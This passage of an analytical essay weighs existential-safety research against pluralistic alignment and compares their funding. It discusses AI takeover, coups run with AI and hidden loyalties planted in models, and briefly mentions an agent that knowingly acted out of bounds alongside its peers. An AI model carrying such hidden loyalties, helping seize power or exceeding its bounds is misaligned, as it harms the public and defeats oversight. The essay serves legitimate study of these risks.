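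Critics accuse people who focus on existential risk of neglecting who controls AI's values. Some mean that the topic is missing from existential-safety research. Others mean that a narrow group sets the research agenda and so decides what counts as safe. Still others mean that talk of extinction strengthens the companies that already control AI. Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, researchers could write mostly about the control of AI and still all come from a few universities.

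### What critics would have to show

The claim that the topic is missing is the easiest to check. A critic could collect the agendas and grants of existential-safety organisations, count how many deal with who controls AI's values, and say how many would be enough. LaCroix comes close to this claim when he calls the governance and institutional side of alignment "comparatively under-theorised", but he gives no count and is describing alignment research in general. Smart and colleagues did count, but the 94 papers they examined came from mainstream value alignment research.

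Some support comes from inside the community, but it rests on personal memories, which conflict and are weak evidence either way. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) recalls that a decade ago longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, very often concentrated on events that would kill everyone. One reader replied that he remembered more talk of positive visions at that time, and that the focus on extinction was unusually strong only two or three years ago.

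The best-known statement of the charge about a narrow group is "AI safety on whose terms?", a 2023 *Science* editorial by the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar summarises the editorial as a case against a narrow technical approach. He and Nelson want researchers to study an AI system's risks within the wider social systems where people use it.

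This matters for control because it changes who can judge safety. If safety is a property of the model alone, engineers can test for it in a laboratory. But suppose a welfare office gives claimants a chatbot that refuses every request for weapons instructions and regularly misunderstands people with poor English. The claimants would probably notice the fault before an engineer did, and they could reasonably call it a safety problem if it left them unable to pay their rent.

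Lazar also helped organise the meeting described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). The meeting brought AI safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability. Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, called community advocacy groups "a notable omission" from much AI safety work, but did not say what role they should play.

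Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, made a harsher accusation in a 2022 *Wired* article, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*. She blames effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available, for steering AI research and setting off a race to build harmful systems.

Other critics have looked at the movement's money and history. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022) described it as concentrating decisions in "a small set of technocrats". The article opens with Carrick Flynn, who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and ran for Congress with $11 million of support from a political committee that the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried had set up. Crary (2026), in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*,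 argues that longtermism began in Silicon Valley and that the usual story, in which Oxford philosophers developed Peter Singer's 1972 argument about global poverty, leaves out the movement's roots in AI circles.

This evidence suggests that the group was small, well funded and close to the industry. The charge also requires that a broader group would have chosen different priorities, and that the narrow group's choices bind everyone else. On the second point, Flynn lost his primary despite the $11 million spent to elect him. The fear of existential risk could also be correct even if it began among rich people in California.

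People on the other side of American politics also complain that the wrong people are defining safety. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana of the venture capital firm Founders Fund objects to using one term for both human extinction and the diversity of generated images. He thinks the confusion benefits diversity campaigners who are "very good at navigating bureaucracies". Nelson would probably disagree with him about who the wrong people are.

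Talk of extinction could strengthen AI companies. Warning that a product might end the world also advertises its power, and lawmakers who believe the warning might license only firms that can afford elaborate tests. Fear can also lead people to found AI companies, hoping to build the technology more carefully than their rivals would. Hutchinson notes that OpenAI and DeepMind talked a lot about keeping the world safe when they began. She adds that later events, such as the turnover of OpenAI's board, made it obvious how much some key people seemed to want power.

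MacAskill made a bigger concession to Wiblin when he said that many people who worry about existential risk favour "quite intense concentration of power". He disagrees with them but doesn't think their view is crazy. If each developer of superintelligence independently had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 2% with a single developer and about 64% with 50 (1 − 0.98^50). On these invented numbers, anyone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe should want a monopoly. MacAskill's main objection concerns what the monopolist does afterwards, which the calculation leaves out. He thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views, and that people who rise to total power tend to be worse than average.

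So fear of extinction can be a reason to give a few organisations control over AI. To show that it has led to such control, a critic would need a case such as a licensing law, with evidence that lawmakers passed it because they feared extinction and that the largest companies gained from it. The effect of this fear would be hard to separate from the effect of the industry's promises. AI Now Institute's *Consulting the Record* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, telling a television interviewer in 2025 that AI might help cure all diseases within a decade. A promise like that can win a company money and political goodwill without any mention of extinction.

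### Aligned with whom?

LaCroix's 2026 paper explains in more detail why control over values might need separate attention. He starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one person (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent), who may not do it as the principal would like. For example, a landlord might hire someone to manage a flat whose priorities differ from hers. She also can't see what he does all day, so problems could arise even if their priorities matched.

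LaCroix treats an AI system as the agent and people as its principals. He then distinguishes three sources of misalignment, which he calls axes:

- **Objectives.** The goal that developers give the system differs from what the principal really wants.
- **Information.** The principal can't observe, understand or verify what the system does.
- **Principals.** Several people have an interest in the system, and they want different things.

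His main example is software that predicts crime. Police may want less crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so developers train the software on past arrests. Arrests partly reflect where police have patrolled, so the software sends officers back to the same neighbourhoods, where they make more arrests, which become evidence for sending them again. Residents can't inspect or correct the software, and their interests may differ from the police department's. The example involves all three axes, and progress on one can make another worse. For instance, consulting every neighbourhood might make it harder for developers to write down a single goal.

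The phrase "relative principals" in LaCroix's title expresses the view that a system can only be aligned relative to someone. The crime software could be well aligned relative to the police and badly aligned relative to the residents. "This model is aligned" is therefore an incomplete claim, like "this town is nearby". LaCroix would instead ask whether the model is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to align it.

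He calls the problem structural because it arises when principals who disagree delegate to a system they can't fully see. He thinks a better training method or moral theory would help only with the objectives axis. For the rest he wants institutions, such as audits and incident reports to reduce secrecy, and public consultation and democratic oversight to decide whose interests count. He also expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. He contrasts such systems with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which had a narrow goal and few people with a direct stake in it. His claim that alignment will get harder is a structural argument, which he doesn't test.

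LaCroix says little about existential risk. He accepts that debates about hypothetical superintelligence have clarified important concepts, but complains that their legacy can obscure the failures of systems already in use. In a footnote he cites Peter Eckersley's observation that most worries about aligning future general AI come from "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals can all give a system reasons to seek power. His argument is about neglect. He doesn't argue that extinction is unlikely, or that fear of it has taken staff or money from anyone.

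Someone can accept LaCroix's whole framework and still work on extinction first, and one step in his argument supports doing so. He says that as the number of principals grows, the values they all share shrink to almost nothing, or to abstractions such as justice that are too vague to guide a machine. But nearly all principals want to survive, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in their case for a ban, and that aim can be turned into specific tests, such as whether a model will help make a nerve agent.

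His division of the principals is less helpful for studying control. He defines "shareholders" as people who create, deploy, use, regulate or profit from a system, and "stakeholders" as those it affects. The groups can overlap, but a teenager with a free chatbot account still counts as a shareholder alongside the company's chief executive, even though only the executive can change what the model is told to do.

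### The reply from existential safety

People who work on existential safety can point to their own research on control, much of it from 2025 and 2026. Some of this research is about people rather than rogue AI.

In August 1991, Soviet coup plotters ordered an elite unit to storm the Moscow building where Boris Yeltsin was sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's 2025 report *AI-enabled coups* examines what could happen if such people were replaced by AI systems, which might not refuse. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal only to him. A developer could hide a secret loyalty in systems that an army later buys. A small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than people at strategy, hacking or weapons design. The report recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with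 coups, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions.

A commenter on the report's launch post granted that a successful coup would be some evidence that alignment works, since the AI would have handed power to the person who asked for it. But the commenter also thought that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to supervise it, so a misaligned system could very easily take power for itself. If so, work to prevent coups also helps prevent AI takeover.

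In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose influence over governments and economies without anyone plotting to take it. Governments and economies serve people partly because they can't run without them. A state that needs workers to pay taxes and soldiers to obey orders has reasons to listen to both. As AI does more of the work, those reasons weaken, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Competition discourages any one company or country from limiting its use of AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting the role of AI in some decisions, strengthening democratic institutions, and studying how to keep whole societies aligned with their members.

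Others in the field have argued since at least 2023 that solving alignment is not enough for a good future. Companies have strong reasons to make AI good at the tasks customers set, because customers pay for it and raters can easily judge a poem or a piece of code. They have weaker reasons to make AI promote a just society, which raters can't judge in the same way and customers don't pay for. AI that faithfully serves its owners could therefore run companies that pollute rivers or buy political influence. Those making this argument propose remedies such as more moral reflection and wider moral concern, especially among the people likely to control advanced AI, and so concede much of what the critics say.

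MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, come closest to pluralistic alignment. By character they mean an AI system's stable dispositions in ethically significant situations, such as how obedient or honest it is. In one of their scenarios, a general planning a coup tells an AI to make the new regiment it is building loyal to him alone. An AI trained to follow any instruction that no rule forbids complies, while one with a different character refuses and reports him. Character also matters in ordinary use, as when someone asks a chatbot how to vote, because small effects add up over hundreds of millions of conversations. MacAskill and Davidson want people to work out what characters AI systems should have and get companies to build systems with those characters.

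They take seriously the objection that such work will make little difference, because competition will force companies to build what sells and users will tell their AI what to do anyway. They reply that leading chatbots already differ noticeably, that early systems will shape what the public expects of later ones, and that markets put little pressure on behaviour in rare situations. The last point is the most convincing, since a company would lose very few customers by training its model to refuse to help with a coup. It is weaker for everyday political answers, because users see them all the time and some will leave if they dislike them.

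So the topic did receive attention in 2025 and 2026. Hutchinson describes a significant shift in longtermists' focus from extinction towards risks such as extreme concentration of power. She mentions as possible reasons that alignment now looks more promising, that US government is in a worse state than expected, and that AI is advancing slowly enough for ambitious people to plan but perhaps too fast for governments to respond. She isn't sure the shift is justified, and worries that she is partly deferring to the "general zeitgeist".

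MacAskill replied to her with a survey from a February summit on existential security about where a highly capable person should work. The 16 respondents put AI-enabled concentration of human power first and misaligned power-seeking AI second. He warned that the sample was tiny and probably skewed. Fair treatment of people with different values wasn't among the nine options. The closest option, AI character, came sixth, behind biological risk.

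MacAskill also guessed that the effective altruism and AI safety communities still give 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, to AI safety as to preventing people from using AI to concentrate power. At those ratios, work on concentration of power gets about 1% to 9% of the combined total. His guess doesn't cover pluralistic alignment.

MacAskill also gave a more radical reply, that AI safety has always been about "who we want to guide the future". He puts the chance that humanity survives an AI takeover until at least 2100 at over 50%, and perhaps 80% or more, because a superintelligence would need almost no resources to keep some people alive. Another reader thought there were compelling arguments that extinction was the most likely outcome. A third asked whether, on MacAskill's view, AI safety was more about "empowering the right people" than about aligning any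 technology, which for people like Gebru would raise the question of who chooses those people.

### A firm that no faction can capture

Suppose an AI company adopts every remedy in the report on coups. Outside auditors search its models for hidden loyalties, no executive can alter a model alone, the models refuse to help anyone seize power, and several governments have access to the same capabilities. Suppose also that the six employees who wrote the guidelines for the model's behavior all regard assisted dying as a private medical choice. When users in a country where assisted dying is legal ask about it, the model explains the procedure and suggests a clinic, but mentions moral objections only if the user brings them up. Millions of people then receive the six employees' opinion as neutral advice, even though nobody has seized power.

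In LaCroix's terms, this company does well on objectives, because the model follows the document, and on information, because auditors can see what the model does. But it fails on principals. A company could also fail in the opposite way, by putting every line of its document to a representative assembly of users while its chief executive kept a secret way to control the model. The process would be pluralistic, but the chief executive could still use the model to seize power.

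MacAskill and Davidson care about what such a document contains. Their scenarios include rules that a company develops with input from both political parties, and an AI constitution that rival countries negotiate together. But their "compromise alignment" seeks terms acceptable to "a broad coalition of those with hard power". Their practical reason is that powerful governments will eventually make demands of AI, and an agreement reached in advance could prevent a panic or a war. A religious minority with no army and few seats in parliament has little to bargain with. The six employees' view of assisted dying could easily survive such a negotiation, because military leaders don't care about that issue.

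MacAskill told Wiblin he would give AI "prosocial drives" and perhaps a very broad or uncontroversial vision of a good outcome, without making it promote a particular moral view. Wiblin said many people find it creepy for a model to weigh their request against its own plan to improve them, and might not want to use a model designed by people with very different philosophical commitments. Someone also has to decide what is uncontroversial. The six employees may sincerely believe their document is neutral on assisted dying if everyone they know agrees with them about it.

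Involving more governments in writing an AI's values would help. MacAskill thinks a project run by several democracies would be safer than one run by the United States alone, because they are unlikely to all become authoritarian and each would want the AI's constitution to forbid helping with a coup. He admits a "huge tension" between this idea and his opposition to concentrated power, since critics fear that the project would have to eliminate its competitors. The governments could also agree on a rule against coups without asking their citizens what they think about anything else.

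The existential-safety reply thus answers the claim that the topic is missing, if the topic is the seizure of power. It is a much weaker answer to the charge that a narrow group decides what counts as safe. Davidson co-wrote both the report on coups and the paper on AI character, and both came from Forethought, where MacAskill also works. The reply is mixed on company power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar ask AI companies to give up exclusive access to their most powerful systems, a request that an industry lobbyist would be unlikely to make. But their proposals don't show whether earlier warnings about extinction helped those companies become so powerful.

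People who disagree with the six employees would need a way to challenge the document. OpenAI's public survey let people comment on its Model Spec, but the company decided which changes to make. The account of the Stanford workshop raises the question of how people could stay engaged with a model's rules as citizens do with a constitution, through lawsuits or civil disobedience. One participant, Rishi Bommasani, suggested that greater transparency may be the key, because outsiders need to see how companies develop a model before they can tell where to intervene. LaCroix warns that even a procedure everyone accepts as fair would give more influence to people with expertise and inside information. Parliaments have the same defect, but the users of this company's model can't remove the six employees the way voters can remove a government.

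## Can the same research serve both aims?

A procedure that let users overrule the six employees would make their model more pluralistic and might also make catastrophe less likely. If pluralism work often has this kind of spillover (a high s in the crowding-out test), an engineer who chooses it over catastrophic-risk work gives up much less risk reduction.

In a 2020 essay, Critch estimated something close to s by scoring ten areas of AI research on how much they help existential safety. His views came mostly from two years of work on ARCHES, his report with Krueger. ARCHES suggests directions for new research, such as studying how the leading AI systems of each period behave in social dilemmas, where everyone loses if each party looks after only itself. In the essay, he scored existing fields to help students and researchers choose between them.

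### One researcher's scores

Five of the ten fields bear most closely on pluralism or on who controls AI. All scores are out of 10.

| Field | What researchers try to do | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Learn what people want in a form that can guide an AI system | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Fairness | Keep a system's decisions fair, under various definitions | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
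| Computational social choice | Make group decisions from individual views | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Hold people and institutions responsible for what their AI does | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | Make a system's reasoning understandable to people | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Educational value means what a researcher learns about existential safety by working in the field, whatever the work achieves. Accountability scores low on it because little technical work existed. Critch calls his scores "entirely subjective" and did not base them on a survey or data.

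Pluralistic alignment isn't one of the ten fields Critch scores, so his scores apply to it only through the most closely related fields. It requires finding out what people want (preference learning) and then combining the answers (social choice), and Critch scores these two fields near opposite ends of his scale. He thinks companies will mostly use preference learning to sell products and advertisements, and that they will pay for it anyway. One reader objected, correctly, that fairness and social choice both need preference learning. But if companies will develop it regardless, an extra researcher may still do more good elsewhere.

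Computational social choice is the study of how algorithms can model and carry out group decisions based on what individuals know, want and do. Suppose 100 users rank three ways for a chatbot to handle assisted dying. It could give only the facts, add the main moral objections, or decline to answer. Forty users rank these as facts, objections, decline. Thirty-five rank them as decline, objections, facts, and 25 as objections, decline, facts. If the option with the most first choices wins, the chatbot gives only the facts. But 60 users prefer adding the objections to giving only the facts, and 65 prefer it to declining. If the winner is instead the option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote, the chatbot adds the objections. The two rules lead to different chatbot behavior even though both count every user equally.

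Critch expected all five fields to be less neglected by 2030. His scale makes this hard to check because it combines a field's size with how large he would like it to be. He was probably right about preference learning, since companies now routinely use human feedback to turn raw models into products. The evidence on social choice is mixed. OpenAI has consulted the public on its Model Spec, but Kazeev and Phan cite a 2024 position paper by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues arguing that social choice should guide alignment, which suggests it mostly wasn't doing so yet. This evidence doesn't show whether 4 out of 10 will be the right score in 2030.

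### Preparing for what the public will demand

It isn't obvious how a better voting rule would help prevent human extinction. Critch's argument starts from "governance demands", which are social and political pressures for AI to have, or avoid, some large effect on society, such as "AI technology should be fair" or "AI technology should not lead to human extinction". Lawmakers rarely require what looks technically impossible. If the method for meeting a demand is ten years of research away, a large company can plausibly say that nobody could meet it. That claim is less plausible if the method is one year away, and even less so if it already exists.

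Researchers can therefore anticipate a demand and publish work on how to meet it, which makes the demand look reasonable before anyone drafts a law. Critch insists that researchers not exaggerate how complete their solutions are. On this view, fairness research can help prevent extinction even if unfair loan decisions never kill anyone, because it helps establish that the public can make demands of AI companies and have them met.

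A reader replied that many demands are unjust or useless, such as demands for regulations that protect established firms from new competitors. Critch agreed that researchers should concentrate on legitimate demands. He still valued work on fairness because people fight less when things are fairer. He cared more that researchers were thinking about fairness at all than that they had found the best definition.

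Social choice scores higher than fairness because it prepares for a demand that Critch thinks is still to come. If developers learn to align powerful AI with individual users, they will face pressure to sell it, and millions of people and firms will each have a capable system working for them. Events will then move too fast for people to monitor, so other algorithms will have to do some of the monitoring, and they will need rules that society as a whole can accept. Critch thinks existing legal norms are much better than the replacements computer scientists tend to propose, so he wants more resources to go to the computer scientists who have thought hardest about group decisions. He opposes leaving future AI systems to work out the rules, because people who hadn't studied the problem couldn't judge the answers.

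He bases his high score for accountability on a comparison with drug companies. A company that wants to develop synthetic viruses must get authorisation, follow standard safety procedures and let outsiders audit it. In 2020 an AI company could build something more dangerous than most viruses and set its own rules, provided it kept the work private. Critch hoped that researchers' unease about opaque products would extend to opaque companies. The contrast is weaker now that the European Union has an AI Act, but his reasoning doesn't depend on AI being entirely unregulated.

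### Christiano's objections

Christiano disputed much of this in the comments. One objection concerned research on keeping AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions, which Critch had also scored at 1. Critch seemed to assume that companies release a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level, so research would bring the release forward without making the released system more reliable. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together.

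Suppose a company releases a system when its reliability and speed add up to 100. Reliability is 40, and speed is 40 and rising by 10 a year. The company will release the system in two years, with reliability still at 40. If research raises reliability to 50, the release comes after one year, and the system is more reliable. The research speeds up deployment in both accounts, but they differ on whether the released system is safer. Critch confirmed that he assumed something like a fixed level of reliability, because he thinks reliability dominates release decisions. Neither of them offered data on how companies decide.

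Christiano also thought Critch had left out the main reason to work on alignment. AI systems might try to do things that nobody wants, which could be very bad if they were far more competent than people. Giving developers better control over what their systems try to do reduces that danger directly. Critch had objected that using aligned AI to govern dangerous technology came close to taking over the world in the name of safety. Christiano opposed such plans too, but pointed out that aligned AI could also help people negotiate and draft agreements.

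Christiano thought that people in a society too complicated to follow would need AI that represents their interests well in understanding and influencing that society, which is again mostly a matter of aligning a system with its user. He strongly favoured improving institutions directly and making AI better at tasks that help guide society, but he didn't think this work looked much like computational social choice, or that computer scientists were the best people to do it.

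Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency doesn't make society healthier, and could hasten its destruction. He wanted AI systems to fit into society as well as serve their users. For that, outsiders should be able to see what a system does, whom it benefits and whether it is fair. Otherwise, he thought, people would fight over it. He thought existential failure was most likely to come from problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

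### Three outcomes

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, summarised the dispute in another comment by distinguishing three kinds of progress. Capability is what AI can do. Atomic alignment is getting one system to serve one user, and social alignment is getting all AI systems, taken together, to serve society. If atomic alignment falls behind capability, the future contains almost nothing of value. If atomic alignment keeps up but social alignment doesn't, a small minority may gain absolute power, or factions may go to war. If both keep up, everyone benefits.

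Kosoy prefers C to B and B to A, though she allows that some versions of B could be worse than A. She thinks the right priority depends on how fast each kind of alignment would advance by default, how hard each is, whether social alignment has to wait for atomic alignment, and how bad B would be for people outside the elite. She is less convinced than Critch that social alignment should come first.

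Christiano asked how research on social alignment would prevent B, since a group that already held all the power would have little reason to adopt a fairer way of making decisions. This is also a serious problem for pluralism work, because a company can ignore even an excellent aggregation rule. Kosoy answered that politicians would have to impose the solution, and that research can at least give them a specific one.

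As Christiano suspected, the scores depend on a factual disagreement about where most of the danger comes from. Critch's score for social choice is far too high if the danger comes from single systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, but his score for preference learning is easier to defend if the danger comes from many obedient systems interacting. The attack on Hugging Face fits both accounts, since the agent knew it was out of bounds and knew its peers were doing the same.

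### Which kinds of pluralism could help?

Supporters of pluralism claim that it would reduce conflict among AI systems with different principals and make control of AI more legitimate in the public's eyes. Both claims are plausible, but neither shows which methods would help.

Research on aggregation rules could do the most to serve both aims. Suppose five governments share control of a powerful system and disagree about when to shut it down. They might sign an agreement they would otherwise refuse if it used a rule that all of them could inspect and that was hard to cheat. The same rule would do nothing for human survival if a company used it to choose a chatbot's tone. Aggregation could even add to the danger, because, as Kosoy noted, if a few AI systems take instructions from everybody, anyone who hijacks the interface gains enormous power.

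Work on steerable models has more in common with technical safety research, since both need a model to keep to what someone has specified. Safety testers could also look for weaknesses in a model's safeguards by steering it to reason like a terrorist or a coup plotter. But attackers use the same ability, and *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) lists "rule-breaking persona adoption" among the ways people get models to ignore their restrictions. The overlap may also be smaller than it looks. Kazeev and Phan cite research suggesting that a model's own values and the values it adopts from a prompt work through different internal mechanisms. If so, an engineer could become very good at making a model argue like a Catholic theologian without learning much about what it would do unprompted.

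Building a model that matches a population's answers probably has the least to offer. Negotiators might use such a model to estimate how several publics would react to limits on AI before committing to a treaty. But the share of "yes" answers it gives to a survey question is weak evidence of what it will do when it controls a computer. A propagandist could also use it to test messages. Critch similarly worries that research on how people and machines make decisions could help advertisers control public opinion.

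### Pluralism above a fixed floor

One way to combine the two aims is to set limits on pluralism, as Kazeev and Phan propose. Their June 2026 position paper treats alignment as constrained optimisation, in which the model should be as competent as possible, measured by whether it solves the user's actual problem, while staying accurate, honest and lawful. It may not trade even a little honesty for a lot of competence. If no useful answer satisfies all three constraints, the model can always refuse.

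Such a model would write a persuasive sales pitch but would not invent a customer's testimonial. It also would not exaggerate a drug's benefits to a patient, even if doing so made her more likely to take it and recover. Kazeev and Phan worry about such well-meant lies because a system trained purely on outcomes would learn that they work.

Above the floor, they leave a good deal of room for pluralism. Models should adapt their language and manners to local custom, and should present the range of reasonable views on real trade-offs, such as economic growth against conservation. They should not present bribery as acceptable because it is locally normal, or reproduce misogyny as often as a population expresses it. The proposal is therefore most compatible with Overton pluralism and least compatible with distributional pluralism.

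The floor could help prevent catastrophe, though Kazeev and Phan didn't design it mainly for that. An honest model would be easier to oversee because developers could place more trust in its reports about its own plans. Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" to mean that rules should apply predictably to everyone, including the state, and that AI should not help users gain arbitrary power. A model that met this standard would presumably refuse to help with a coup. But the floor describes how a model should behave, not how to make a very capable model behave that way.

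The paper relies on existing surveys and studies, and doesn't compare a model trained this way with an ordinary one. Some of the surveys are also weaker evidence than Kazeev and Phan need. About nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say that getting a job through personal connections is common, and 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. These answers describe how things work, so someone who hates corruption could give them. Better evidence is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable.

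Critics may also say that the floor is itself a set of Western values. Kazeev and Phan accept that they write from within a tradition, but argue that each part of the floor can be judged by something other than public opinion. Accuracy, for example, can be checked against reality, and competence against results. The argument is convincing for accuracy but weaker for lawfulness, because people have to decide which institutions count as evidence that rules apply predictably, and those who lose under the rules may disagree. Someone still has to choose the floor, so it narrows the question of whose values AI follows without settling it.

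### Supporting good lives as well as preventing harm

Laukkonen and colleagues, whose May 2026 paper has contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, call most existing work "negative alignment" because it teaches systems what to avoid. A model can pass every safety test and still flatter its users or make them dependent. They want "positive alignment", which would mean building systems that remain safe and also actively support human and ecological flourishing, with users and communities deciding what flourishing means for them.

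They present this as a complement to safety research. They call intent alignment a necessary building block, since developers who can't get a system to follow their intentions are unlikely to get it to support anything as complicated as a good life. They also think safety research could benefit in turn. Safety teams now tend to deal with harms one at a time, sometimes only after the damage is done, whereas a model trained towards good conduct might avoid harms nobody had thought to forbid.

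If that worked, it would be a large spillover, but the support for it is an analogy. Psychologists spent most of the twentieth century studying illness before they began to study wellbeing, and some found that building up people's strengths also reduced psychiatric symptoms. Results from human patients can't show whether a language model trained to support wellbeing would refuse to help make a nerve agent.

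Laukkonen and colleagues report an experiment in which the Collective Intelligence Project, working with Anthropic, asked about 1,000 people to help write principles for a model and then trained a model on them. The model showed less bias on several social measures and did equally well on performance benchmarks. This is evidence that public input need not make a model less capable, but bias tests do not measure whether the model became less likely to contribute to a catastrophe.

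### Does making AI acceptable speed up the danger?

In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025), a researcher at the Astera Institute, gives a reason to think s could be negative. He thinks the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it gives to whoever uses it, whether or not it escapes human control. It could help people discover what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity. Alignment can make one company's system refuse to provide the recipe, but armies and terrorists can build or modify systems that won't refuse.

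Like Critch, Nielsen thinks that alignment work speeds up deployment by making AI easier to sell. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano began developing in the mid-2010s to align AI. The technique made ChatGPT far more polite than earlier chatbots, which helped it become one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history. That success helped start a race to superintelligence. Nielsen concludes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

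The example shows that safety work can speed up commercial development, but not by how much, because companies wanted polite chatbots anyway and might soon have found another way to make them. It also doesn't settle Christiano's question about deployment, since a system that arrives a year earlier but behaves better could still be better on balance. Nielsen would answer that good behaviour in one system matters little once others have the same power without the restraint.

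Nielsen's argument is about alignment in general, but it applies to pluralism wherever wider appeal brings in more customers. The effect is probably smaller than in Nielsen's example, because chatbots sold extremely well before companies gave pluralism much attention. Research on aggregation rules for governments would do even less to speed up sales.

Nielsen proposes that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, particularly for governance and defence. This test separates these cases better than the word "pluralism" does. A voting method that a regulator could use to set rules for every company would pass, while a private survey that helps one company adjust its model for new markets would fail, even if both used the same algorithm.

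Spreading power more widely has its own risks. Laukkonen and colleagues want many communities to adapt AI to their own values, and expect most of the experimentation to happen on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. But Nielsen himself cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model to be far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. A village that retrains a model to respect its customs takes some power away from AI companies, but it needs the same access to the model as a cult that wants a weapon. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that companies with closed models could offer add-on modules for different groups instead. That would keep the weights from the cult, but the village would again need the company's permission.

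## Do the two fields draw on the same money and people?

Research that builds capacity outside the AI companies, as Nielsen recommends, needs funding from outside those companies. Catastrophic-risk work and pluralism get most of their outside money from different donors, so a grant to one field seldom directly reduces the other's budget. But a few funders support both, and some researchers could work in either field.

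### Money for catastrophic-risk work

In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

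Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the $10 million grant 12 days after its staff first discussed it.

This funder names staff time as the main limit on its work and expects a wave of new donors, so lack of money isn't holding it back. Only a few dozen people in the world make grants for AI safety. If one of them took on pluralism as well, the immediate effect would be less time for other proposals. Two weeks spent judging a plan for citizens' assemblies couldn't be spent on a plan for biosecurity, even if there were money for both.

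Governments and companies also contribute. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making advanced AI act as people intend. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), about £27 million went to some 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of it, and other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The government promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but the institute later said on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely.

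Some of these projects could also help with steerable models, but the fund's aim is intent alignment, and its description does not mention whose intentions should count.

### Money for pluralism and public participation

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that tests ways for the public to shape AI, is one of the few organisations to name pluralistic alignment among its aims. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2024) lists seven funders. Two of them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, are closely associated with existential safety. The Future of Life Institute published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most advanced AI. A third funder, the Ford Foundation, is a major supporter of AI ethics. The others are the Omidyar and Robert Wood Johnson foundations, OneProject, and Google's charitable arm together with its Jigsaw team.

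At least one pluralism organisation has donors from both camps. The list of donors doesn't show how much each gave or what they would have funded instead. According to its *Funding Partnerships* page, the Collective Intelligence Project accepts only charitable donations and no commercial contracts, even though it works with AI companies.

The companies' own grants for this kind of work have been small. In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI should follow. It has since put more than five times that total into the Alignment Project. This doesn't show that OpenAI moved money from one field to the other, because the payments came three years apart and its income grew enormously in between.

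AI Civics, a newer programme, received $3 million in May 2026. It studies how communities can have a voice in how people create and use AI, and it will start with meetings in public libraries. Data & Society (2026), the research institute that leads it, presents it as a response to people who want accessible ways to take part in governing the technology. The programme is a case of procedural pluralism, and none of its money will fund model training. Few of the people who run library meetings would otherwise be testing whether models can deceive their operators.

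AI Civics gets its money from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, that in October 2025 promised $500 million over five years. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the coalition's subjects as democracy, education, culture, labour and security. Omidyar's president said the coalition's concerns include "whose values shape" AI, but most of its program is AI ethics in a broad sense, and some is arts funding.

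| Source of money | Amount | Period | Purpose | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million, then over $1 billion expected | 2025, then 2026 | Technical safety, security, fieldbuilding | Catastrophic-risk work |
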